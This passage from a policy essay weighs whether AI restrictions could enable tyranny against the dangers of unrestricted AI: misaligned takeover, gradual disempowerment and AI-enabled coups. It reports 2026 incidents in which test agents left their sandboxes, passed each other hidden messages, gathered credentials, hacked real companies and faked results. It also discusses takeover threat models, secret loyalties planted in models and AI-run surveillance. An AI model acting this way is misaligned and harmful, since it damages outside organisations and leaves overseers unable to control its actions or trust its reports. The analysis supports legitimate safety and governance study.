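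All this makes misuse likely, but most misuse falls well short of tyranny. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants have great power over the companies they supervise, but people usually complain that they are slow or too friendly with the industry. It is hard to think of a dictator who rose to power through one of them. People who want to seize a state usually go for the army, the police, the courts and the broadcasters. An AI agency would become about as useful to them if it had files on large numbers of people, its own power to detain them, or physical control of the chips. These deserve more suspicion than the power to refuse a licence.

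A tyranny that grew out of a treaty like the MIRI draft would probably begin inside one country, with help from the treaty, rather than with a takeover of its Executive Council. The council acts only by consensus, so a faction would have to control both Washington and Beijing to direct it. The national agencies that track chips and question researchers are an easier target, since whoever controls a government already appoints their heads. The treaty could also give two repressive governments a reason to overlook each other's conduct at home, because both need the treaty.

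### The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government used discretionary power over AI models in a way that suggests how the early steps could look. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce notified Anthropic that export controls would apply to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026), the legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which are existing rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first major case in which the United States used export law directly against AI models instead of chips.

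The order told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the evidence sound weak, replied that other public models could do the same and that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

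Two weeks later, the government allowed some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of the national security concerns. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these commitments in a letter that The Indian Express quotes. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said that extensive testing was not a bad idea, but objected to "the government picking the customers".

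This power looks worrying when judged by the facts that Step 1 recorded for each power. The department decided alone, gave the company few reasons, and ended the order when it chose to. The order was about foreigners but also cut off every American customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, says that companies now need to consider checking the nationality of people who use their AI. A rule about two models could become a reason to collect information about millions of users. Hanson fears this sort of spread, though here it came about in a different way.

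But the order lasted 18 days. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials used it against political opponents, and critics, including the head of a rival company, could attack the government's approach in public. The episode is fairly good evidence that governments will use broad powers abruptly and with little explanation, but poor evidence about whether anyone could turn those powers into a dictatorship.

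It also complicates the case against new laws. Federal policy at the time was roughly the option with no new binding rules, yet officials could still switch off a product available to hundreds of millions of people because an old law was broad enough. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A licensing law of that kind could leave officials with less discretion than they had in June, while a vague one added to the export rules would give them more.

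### What happens to democracies under emergency powers

Courts, parliaments and elections exist partly to stop an official who goes too far. Political scientists have studied how well they do this in states of emergency, when a government takes extra powers and suspends some rights. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

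They had put the figure at 59% in the first edition of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), and explained how they got it in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy with data from V-Dem, which collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts. These ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. Lührmann and Rooney matched the cases with records of declared emergencies and accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

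Turkey is the paper's main example. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. The government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. It also shut independent news outlets and arrested journalists, so the people who might have organised resistance quickly lost the means to do so.

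The 75% is a relative increase, so it may sound more alarming than it is. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance under an emergency would be 3.5%. It is also unclear how much of the increase the emergency causes. Countries declare emergencies when they are in trouble, and presidents who already want to dismantle democracy are especially keen to declare them. Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse.

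One way around this problem is to look at emergencies that no government can cause. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using up to 1,511 country-year observations. They scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and what powers it then gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected.

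More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more power. By the main estimate, a country one standard deviation higher in executive power had roughly 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected the reverse, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power instead of concentrating on the rescue. This is a concern for AI policy because it suggests that exceptional powers may not even provide the protection used to justify them.

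The result for democracy itself was milder. They found no significant link between the emergency powers a constitution grants and the country's democracy score. The results didn't depend on whether the government had actually declared an emergency. They cite Lührmann and Rooney's work as consistent with theirs, but note that not every emergency encourages democratic decline. Emergencies are common. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the first wave of COVID-19 alone. If each emergency had a large chance of ending a democracy, few democracies would be left.

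Governments seem to respect legal limits fairly often when they declare emergencies, at least on paper. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Curiously, declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Perhaps governments ignore requirements that are too inconvenient. If so, adding more approvals to an AI law may protect people less than its drafters hope.

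A government can also rule by decree without formally declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president issued many orders at the government's initiative that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Data on declared emergencies would miss much of this.

An AI licensing law is not a state of emergency and needn't suspend anybody's right to speak, vote or go to court, so these studies probably overstate the danger from milder restrictions. They apply more directly if a government responds to an AI disaster by decree. However, Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that emergency measures passed as ordinary statutes tend to become permanent, whereas a constitution's emergency provisions offer some assurance that the powers are temporary. A parliament that avoids declaring an emergency over AI may therefore create a power that lasts much longer.

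### Who gets to keep advanced AI

Many rulers have taken emergency powers and silenced their courts, but they or their successors eventually lost power. Foreign armies, revolts and the deaths of dictators have all helped end their rule. The fear is that AI could keep these from ending a tyranny, so the last step in the chain matters most for whether a tyranny would last.

A restriction could help with that step in ways an ordinary coup could not. It would stop rivals at home and abroad from building their own advanced AI. It would also gather the most powerful chips at known sites, some with remote off switches, and give the authorities a list of the people who know how to use the chips. A regime that took over this system and quietly exempted itself from the rules would have no competitor.

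Governments have made such exceptions before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others that joined promised never to build any. Huemer notes that the American president can legally order a nuclear first strike at any time and for any reason. One person can therefore hold enormous power even when a weapon is strictly controlled. An authority enforcing a worldwide AI ban would also have good reasons to want better AI than anyone it was policing, if only to catch people using AI to hide.

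MIRI replies that the present course carries far more authoritarian risk than its proposed agreement, and that reply is strongest here. The agreement would forbid everyone from building superintelligence, including the American and Chinese governments. If the agreement worked, even a regime that controlled every inspector would lack the technology most likely to make its rule permanent. Scher and colleagues add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, so the new powers would be less novel than they sound. To limit misuse, they suggest shared control between countries, narrow legal authority and openness about what inspectors do.

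This is a good argument against the idea that any strict ban leads naturally to permanent tyranny. Its strength depends on what a regime needs to stay in power. The agreement leaves existing models in use, and a government might not need superintelligence to have AI read everyone's messages and pick out likely troublemakers. Scher and colleagues list surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI, but think humanity would probably survive them.

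The ban might also not last. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may eventually have to choose between risking that a secret project builds superintelligence first and leaving the agreement to build it themselves. A ruler who had already disabled the courts could make that choice alone. Ending the ban in an orderly way would also carry risks, because one condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is a single AI project under global monitoring. Such a project would be safer than a race in some ways, but it would put the most powerful technology in one place. Whoever controlled the project or its monitors would then have nearly the power that the agreement was meant to keep anyone from gaining.

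## Step 3: Trace what could go wrong if AI is left unrestricted

Step 2 treated the danger of a restriction as a chain of five events, any of which might not happen. The danger of leaving AI unrestricted should get the same treatment. Otherwise, the danger of a restriction will look unlikely and this one will look certain. "Unrestricted" here means the first option in Step 1, no new binding rules.

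Unrestricted AI could lead to disaster in three main ways. AI systems with goals that nobody intended could take over. People could hand so much of their work and decision-making to AI that they end up with no say, even without being attacked. Or a few people could use AI to seize power over everyone else.

| | Takeover by misaligned AI | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
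| **1. A new power appears** | Companies build AI capable of disempowering humanity | AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work | AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and weapons designers |
| **2. It spreads** | Rivals build such systems too, for fear of falling behind | Firms and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't | Armies and ministries adopt it, or a few people control the best systems |
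| **3. It serves the wrong ends** | The systems pursue goals that nobody intended | The economy, the state and culture respond less and less to what people need | The systems obey one person or a small group, whatever the law says |
| **4. The checks fail** | The systems evade monitoring and shutdown | Strikes, boycotts and votes stop achieving much | The plotters no longer need anyone who might refuse an order |
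| **5. It lasts** | Humans can't take back control | People have nothing left to bargain with | The new rulers use AI to stop anyone from removing them |

The early links in this chain are more likely to hold than those in Step 2. Companies will keep building more capable AI, and customers will keep buying it, unless something stops them, whereas a strict restriction requires legislators or diplomats to agree on something unusual. The later links are much less certain.

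### Takeover by misaligned AI

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues for the first route from four premises, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues summarise in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. Somebody will build it, because companies and countries will fail to hold each other back. Some of it will be misaligned, because alignment is an extremely hard technical problem. Misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because this would help it achieve almost any goal.

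The last premise doesn't assume malice. A system that aimed only to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to acquire computers and resist shutdown. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They showed that for most possible rewards, the best strategy keeps many options open. The proof is about ideal strategies, though, and a real model may have learned a much messier one.

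The second premise depends on how hard companies and countries compete. Justin Cappos, a professor whose views appear in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says the fundamental dilemma is that competition gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls on their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar argument about countries. It adds that a race could end in war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and both sides might expect to win. But it also says China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, which makes the premise less certain.

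Skipping safety work may not even give a country much advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a lead is a poor reason for taking large risks. The same figure also weakens the case for one country pausing alone, since that country would soon fall behind.

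Dung's premises only support the conclusion that an AI would try to take control. To succeed, the AI would have to overcome people who can cut off its electricity, and then keep them from ever regaining control. This step is the hardest to study because nobody can safely test it.

### The evidence from experiments

Researchers can at least test whether models have the abilities that a takeover would require. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception, resistance to shutdown and a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. Three of the reviewers separately rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. If a study failed badly on any of these, they classed its evidence as speculative.

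They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The broadest evidence was for strategic deception, although the models may only have been matching patterns in response to artificial prompts. Two studies of self-copying had opposite results. On balance, the evidence was against situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. No study scored well on realism.

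The review's verdict was mild, even though its authorship and selection of studies might have tilted it towards alarm. Its first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

However, the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which were well out of date by the time it appeared in October 2026. Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. Releasing a model to see whether it can spread across the internet could cause the disaster they are studying. Evidence for this risk will therefore tend to look weaker than evidence for simpler risks, even if the danger is just as great.

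### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The test measured how well several models could hack, in closed environments and with reduced safeguards. For 198 of the 898 problems, no OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer, and the agents stuck on these problems broke in to look for the solutions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes behavior that bears on the third and fourth links of the takeover chain. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and divided up the work. Some abandoned their own problems and started collecting passwords and access that might help the group, which looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but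 the agents carried on. The attack was also pointless, since in many cases they had found the right answer days earlier by cheating and wrongly believed that the grading program would require more.

Human oversight was poor. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their staff accidentally cleared the message board while repairing something else, and the agents built another within days. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company then began stopping the tests. It later locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs.

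After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real.

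According to MeriTalk, Meta has also admitted that one of its models hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that the evaluation group METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

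### Engineering failures or misaligned AI?

Many people think these incidents show only that the companies were careless. The law professor Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, built a faulty enclosure and then described the result in a way that advertised its models. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly argues in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue* that the test was designed to see whether the system could break into things, and it did. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" while it rushed to catch up with Anthropic. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, blames the people who set up the test for underestimating the model.

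An essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, goes further. Its two writers, who claim no special expertise in AI, see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any commercial model with reasonable safeguards. They compare the incidents to test flights, which push aircraft to extremes to learn how they fail.

The usual reply is that bad security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests AI models for security risks, says in *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) that the models understood OpenAI didn't want them to hack another company, "but they did it anyway". Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that a company can be responsible for what its models do without fully controlling them.

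OpenAI's own investigation, published a month after most of these arguments, supports both sides. It confirms that the security was weak. It also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. The result was a model with a tendency that its makers didn't want, which is what misalignment means, even if one also calls it an engineering failure because training is part of engineering. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face but wouldn't have removed that tendency.

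Anthropic described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment (a harness is the software that runs a model). That seems fair for most of the runs, since the models had false information about where they were, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well. The test-flight comparison is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was already on sale. Customers used a version with stronger safeguards, but under this option companies would decide how strong those safeguards should be.

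Still, the incidents fell far short of a takeover. They are decent evidence that capable models can pursue unintended goals and that companies can take weeks to notice, but hardly any evidence that AI could keep control once people tried to take it back. The agents also had a very limited goal, and The Economist notes in *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* that it's unclear what would have happened if the model had pursued other goals.

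### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control without any AI system attacking or disobeying anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with the observation that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, at least much of the time. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them has ever been able to run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been true.

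Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that pay would go to the owners of AI instead, and companies would increasingly produce what those owners wanted or their machines needed. A business that insisted on human oversight would be slower than its rivals and might go bankrupt. People would also stop training for jobs that AI seemed likely to take, which would speed up the change.

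Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and let them vote. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Ideas, too, have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Such an ideology might survive much longer if AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read.

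These changes would make each other worse. People who had lost their economic power might try to get it back through politics, but the companies that had replaced them would have more money for lobbying and influencing public opinion. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but decide very little. In the worse one, they compete with AI-run industries for land and energy, and eventually can't afford basic necessities.

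One objection is that people would notice, and would still have the vote for years after losing their jobs, so they could use it to tax AI and share out the money. Evidence from oil states partly supports this objection. Governments that live on oil tend to be less democratic, which fits the original argument, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. Strong institutions may therefore hold if they are in place early enough. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

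The evidence for this route is weaker than the evidence for takeover. It is mostly economic and historical reasoning about a situation that has never occurred, and the October 2026 review left this route out. But fewer things have to go wrong, since it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### Handing over decisions on purpose

In November 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that a common view inside Anthropic was that humans should eventually give up some authority to AI. Ya Libnan's follow-up story, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), mentions a company slide from several years earlier that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, two rivals, Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive,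 had already defended human authority without naming Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the report's portrayal of the company.

Amodei called the accusation absurd. In a post that NDTV Profit quotes in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", even if AI would govern more efficiently. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often good. But he said that using AI too autonomously to build its own successors may need limits.

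This distinction is clear for a car and for a parliament, but much of what governments do lies in between. Suppose a tax office lets AI pick which returns to audit, then lets it settle disputes, and finally lets it draft the rules, while an official signs everything unread. By the end, humans hardly run that part of the government. Even people who sincerely reject a handover could arrive at one like this, without anyone deciding to. Whether it would count as loss of control depends on whether the officials could take the work back.

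Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's statement matches his earlier writing, but that an AI company's only real alternative to letting AI take charge is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose views Mowshowitz discusses, wants aligned AI to help people monitor and contain misaligned AI. But Barak accepts that people would quickly lose control on the current path, and he doesn't know a good way to set the limit on progress that his plan would need. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects to both sides of the dispute, arguing that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all.

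### AI-enabled seizure of power

Perfectly obedient AI could also be dangerous if it obeyed the wrong person. Every coup so far has needed many people to go along with it, and some have failed because people wouldn't. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could take away this protection. They describe three ways that systems better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could make a coup easier. First, leaders could replace human staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Second, someone could build a secret loyalty into a model during its development, so that an army might buy it without knowing whom it served. Third, a few people could have far better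 AI than anyone else. They say that the most likely plotters are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in established democracies.

Some plotters could succeed without an army of robots. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways to seize power: a military coup, a private group building its own AI-controlled forces, and an elected leader using AI to dismantle the checks on the office. The last looks easiest, because such a leader already commands the police and the civil service. After a purge like Turkey's in 2016, a state normally has to find people to replace its experienced staff. With AI to do their work, a government could dismiss anyone who objected.

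This route depends on several things that haven't happened. Governments would have to give AI much of the work of soldiers and police, and the people who now do that work would have to let them. Courts or rival companies might notice, and their own AI could help them resist, so the danger is greatest when one group is far ahead in AI.

### How a restriction would change each route

Because tyranny can also come about by this third route, a restriction might make lasting tyranny less likely overall. If so, the restriction would have few drawbacks beyond the usual ones of regulation.

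An effective international moratorium would most reduce the risks of takeover and seizure of power, since it would keep anyone from building the systems that both require. It would reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment less. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, which could go on replacing workers and officials for years. Slowing gradual disempowerment would require rules about how people use AI, which would affect far more people than rules about training it.

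Licensing could raise or lower the risk of a seizure of power. Inspectors might find a secret loyalty that a company had missed or built into its AI. But if officials granted only one or two licences, the companies that got them would have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. A president who could revoke those licences could also use that power to pressure the companies to cooperate. Disclosure and testing duties do not have these drawbacks, but they would not stop a company that was open about its plans.

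Restrictions can also weaken the defence. Platformer reports that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to fight off OpenAI's agents because the American government had made companies limit what their best models would do in cybersecurity. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need powerful, unrestricted models, as Gold reports in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (2026). Such models would help attackers too, but a rule that affects only defenders makes loss of control more likely.

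### Two common mistakes

Without restrictions, AI would keep improving, and companies and governments would rely on it more. People who fear restriction often overlook these changes and treat the unrestricted world as safe, or at least familiar, when they compare an ordinary year with the ways an AI agency could go wrong. Newport's assurance that most people have little to worry about personally is reasonable for July 2026, but it may not apply to much more capable models.

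People who fear AI sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat every company failure as a step towards takeover. Miotti said that the Hugging Face attack demonstrated the threat of superintelligent AI, and Sanders supported the ban by saying that a frightening new story appears "nearly every day". Some of these stories are mainly about weak passwords and badly configured tests. A takeover would need models that knowingly act against their makers' wishes and can keep doing so after people try to stop them, and a misconfigured test isn't evidence of either.

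The second mistake can lead legislators to create the wrong powers. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build the means to shut down their systems. Klonick thinks a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, whereas the attack showed that nobody was supervising the company. She prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders. These would also be new binding rules, so even the sceptical reading of the incidents does not support leaving AI unrestricted. They would be much less useful to a would-be tyrant than a power to switch off any model in the country.

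## Step 4: Judge how lasting and how bad each outcome would be

Tyranny and loss of control each cover a huge range of outcomes. Tyranny could mean a dictatorship that falls after thirty years or a police state that lasts a million. Losing control could mean that nobody can remove AI agents from the internet for a decade, or that everyone dies. Anyone who gives each danger a single severity rating is probably rating the first example that came to mind.

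In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that the severity of an AI disaster depends partly on how long it lasts and whether people can still recover. The same is true of a tyranny. Duration is worth judging first because it can easily outweigh cruelty. A regime half as cruel as the Khmer Rouge that lasted 4,000 years instead of four would do about five hundred times the harm, at least if people who aren't born yet count.

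### What has ended totalitarian regimes

Caplan, the economist who warned in 2008 that fear of catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, finds it consoling that the worst regimes in history were brief. In an extract from that work posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan then asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. If it was luck, future rulers could learn from these failures and last much longer.

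Caplan's explanation is based on foreign rivals and on succession, the handover of power when a leader dies or steps down. Rivals can invade, but they can also weaken a regime just by being better places to live. Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A regime can try to keep its future leaders from finding out how much better life is abroad, but then it learns little from its rivals and falls dangerously far behind them. If it lets them find out, it may end up with a leader who no longer believes in the system. 80,000 Hours also lists internal resistance, though its named examples are all of military defeat or a change of leader.

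A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep everyone ignorant without falling behind anybody. Caplan told the Utilitarian Podcast that a crushing tyranny stifling all progress is extremely unlikely while the world has many centres of power, but that a world government would raise the danger to at least medium. Such a tyranny could last for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Step 5 discusses Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it.

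This is an argument against a world government, which an AI treaty would not create. Caplan doubts that anyone could set one up without a third world war. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would stay separate, armed and suspicious of each other, so the check Caplan considers most important would remain.

It might be weaker, however. *David Althaus's Shortform* points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. A worldwide ban would also give repressive governments one less reason to open up, since no country could fall behind in a technology that everyone had agreed not to build.

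The importance of succession is harder to judge. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators lose power before they can die of old age, so death seems to be a minor check on the average dictator. But the average dictator isn't totalitarian. The totalitarian regimes that worry Caplan have already dealt with coups and revolts, so old age may well be the only remaining threat to their leaders' power. Caplan gives Kim Jong-un an 80% chance of ruling North Korea until his death.

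In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a blog post about Orwell, Caplan also argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so little improves until the founding generation has died. He thinks China was then amazingly lucky to get Deng instead of another Maoist fanatic. If he is right, a technology that kept the founders or their opinions in charge would prolong the worst part of a regime.

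All this evidence comes from a handful of regimes in one century, so it can't show that a totalitarian state must fall or that a world state would last. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's extract, noted that a world despot would lack a foreign enemy, one of the usual excuses for extraordinary powers. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, asked for any plausible way to oppress the whole world for more than a hundred generations, given that heredity tends to spoil grand plans within a few. One reply was that a government might genetically engineer people to be docile. AI offers a more direct way, because a regime run by AI wouldn't depend on anyone's descendants.

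### How AI could keep a regime in power

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this might work. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, though it needn't be superintelligent. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

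The institution would first have to preserve its founders' intentions. Written laws do this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI system that had spent years questioning the founders could answer for them, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one.

Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of two failing together is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of a majority failing is about one in a hundred quadrillion. Error-free calculation is also practical, because the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles the duplication each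 step needs. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

The founders would also need AI that carries out their wishes after they die. Every dictator so far has relied on officials and soldiers with desires of their own. Replacing them with AI only helps if the AI is aligned with the dictator, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dictator would face an easier alignment problem than an AI company does, because human-level systems would be enough. These systems could be slow and expensive, since a regime that dominates the world can forbid better ones. Their goals would only have to be close to those of the dictator, who might prefer such systems to several generations of disloyal heirs.

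Even a well-aligned AI might change its mind as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard decision arose. It could give several copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. Copies that had learned less could check on those that had learned more. If some argument reliably made loyal systems disloyal, the institution could keep all of them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or technological progress altogether.

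Finnveden and colleagues admit that this is the least certain part of the argument. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. A disloyal system might also pass every test and then misbehave in a situation that testers could not imitate. The researchers hope that tools for reading an AI's internal computations would catch this. In July 2026, OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agents were cheating and breaking into other computers, so a dictator who put systems like those in charge of the police would be taking a large risk.

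Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and rebels. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or its civilisation this century. At that rate, human civilisation would last about a million years on average before a natural disaster destroyed it. AI could last longer, because it doesn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

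To deal with rebels, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person at all times. Renting enough chips to match a human brain cost around $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year per person, several times the world's average income. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the surveillance would cost about $880 a year per person. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to watch people this closely. If its essential supporters were all loyal machines, it could mostly ignore what people said and only stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or escaping into space.

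The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It explains how a regime could keep that dominance but not how it could gain it. The foreign rivals Caplan discusses therefore remain the main obstacle, particularly if they have their own AI.

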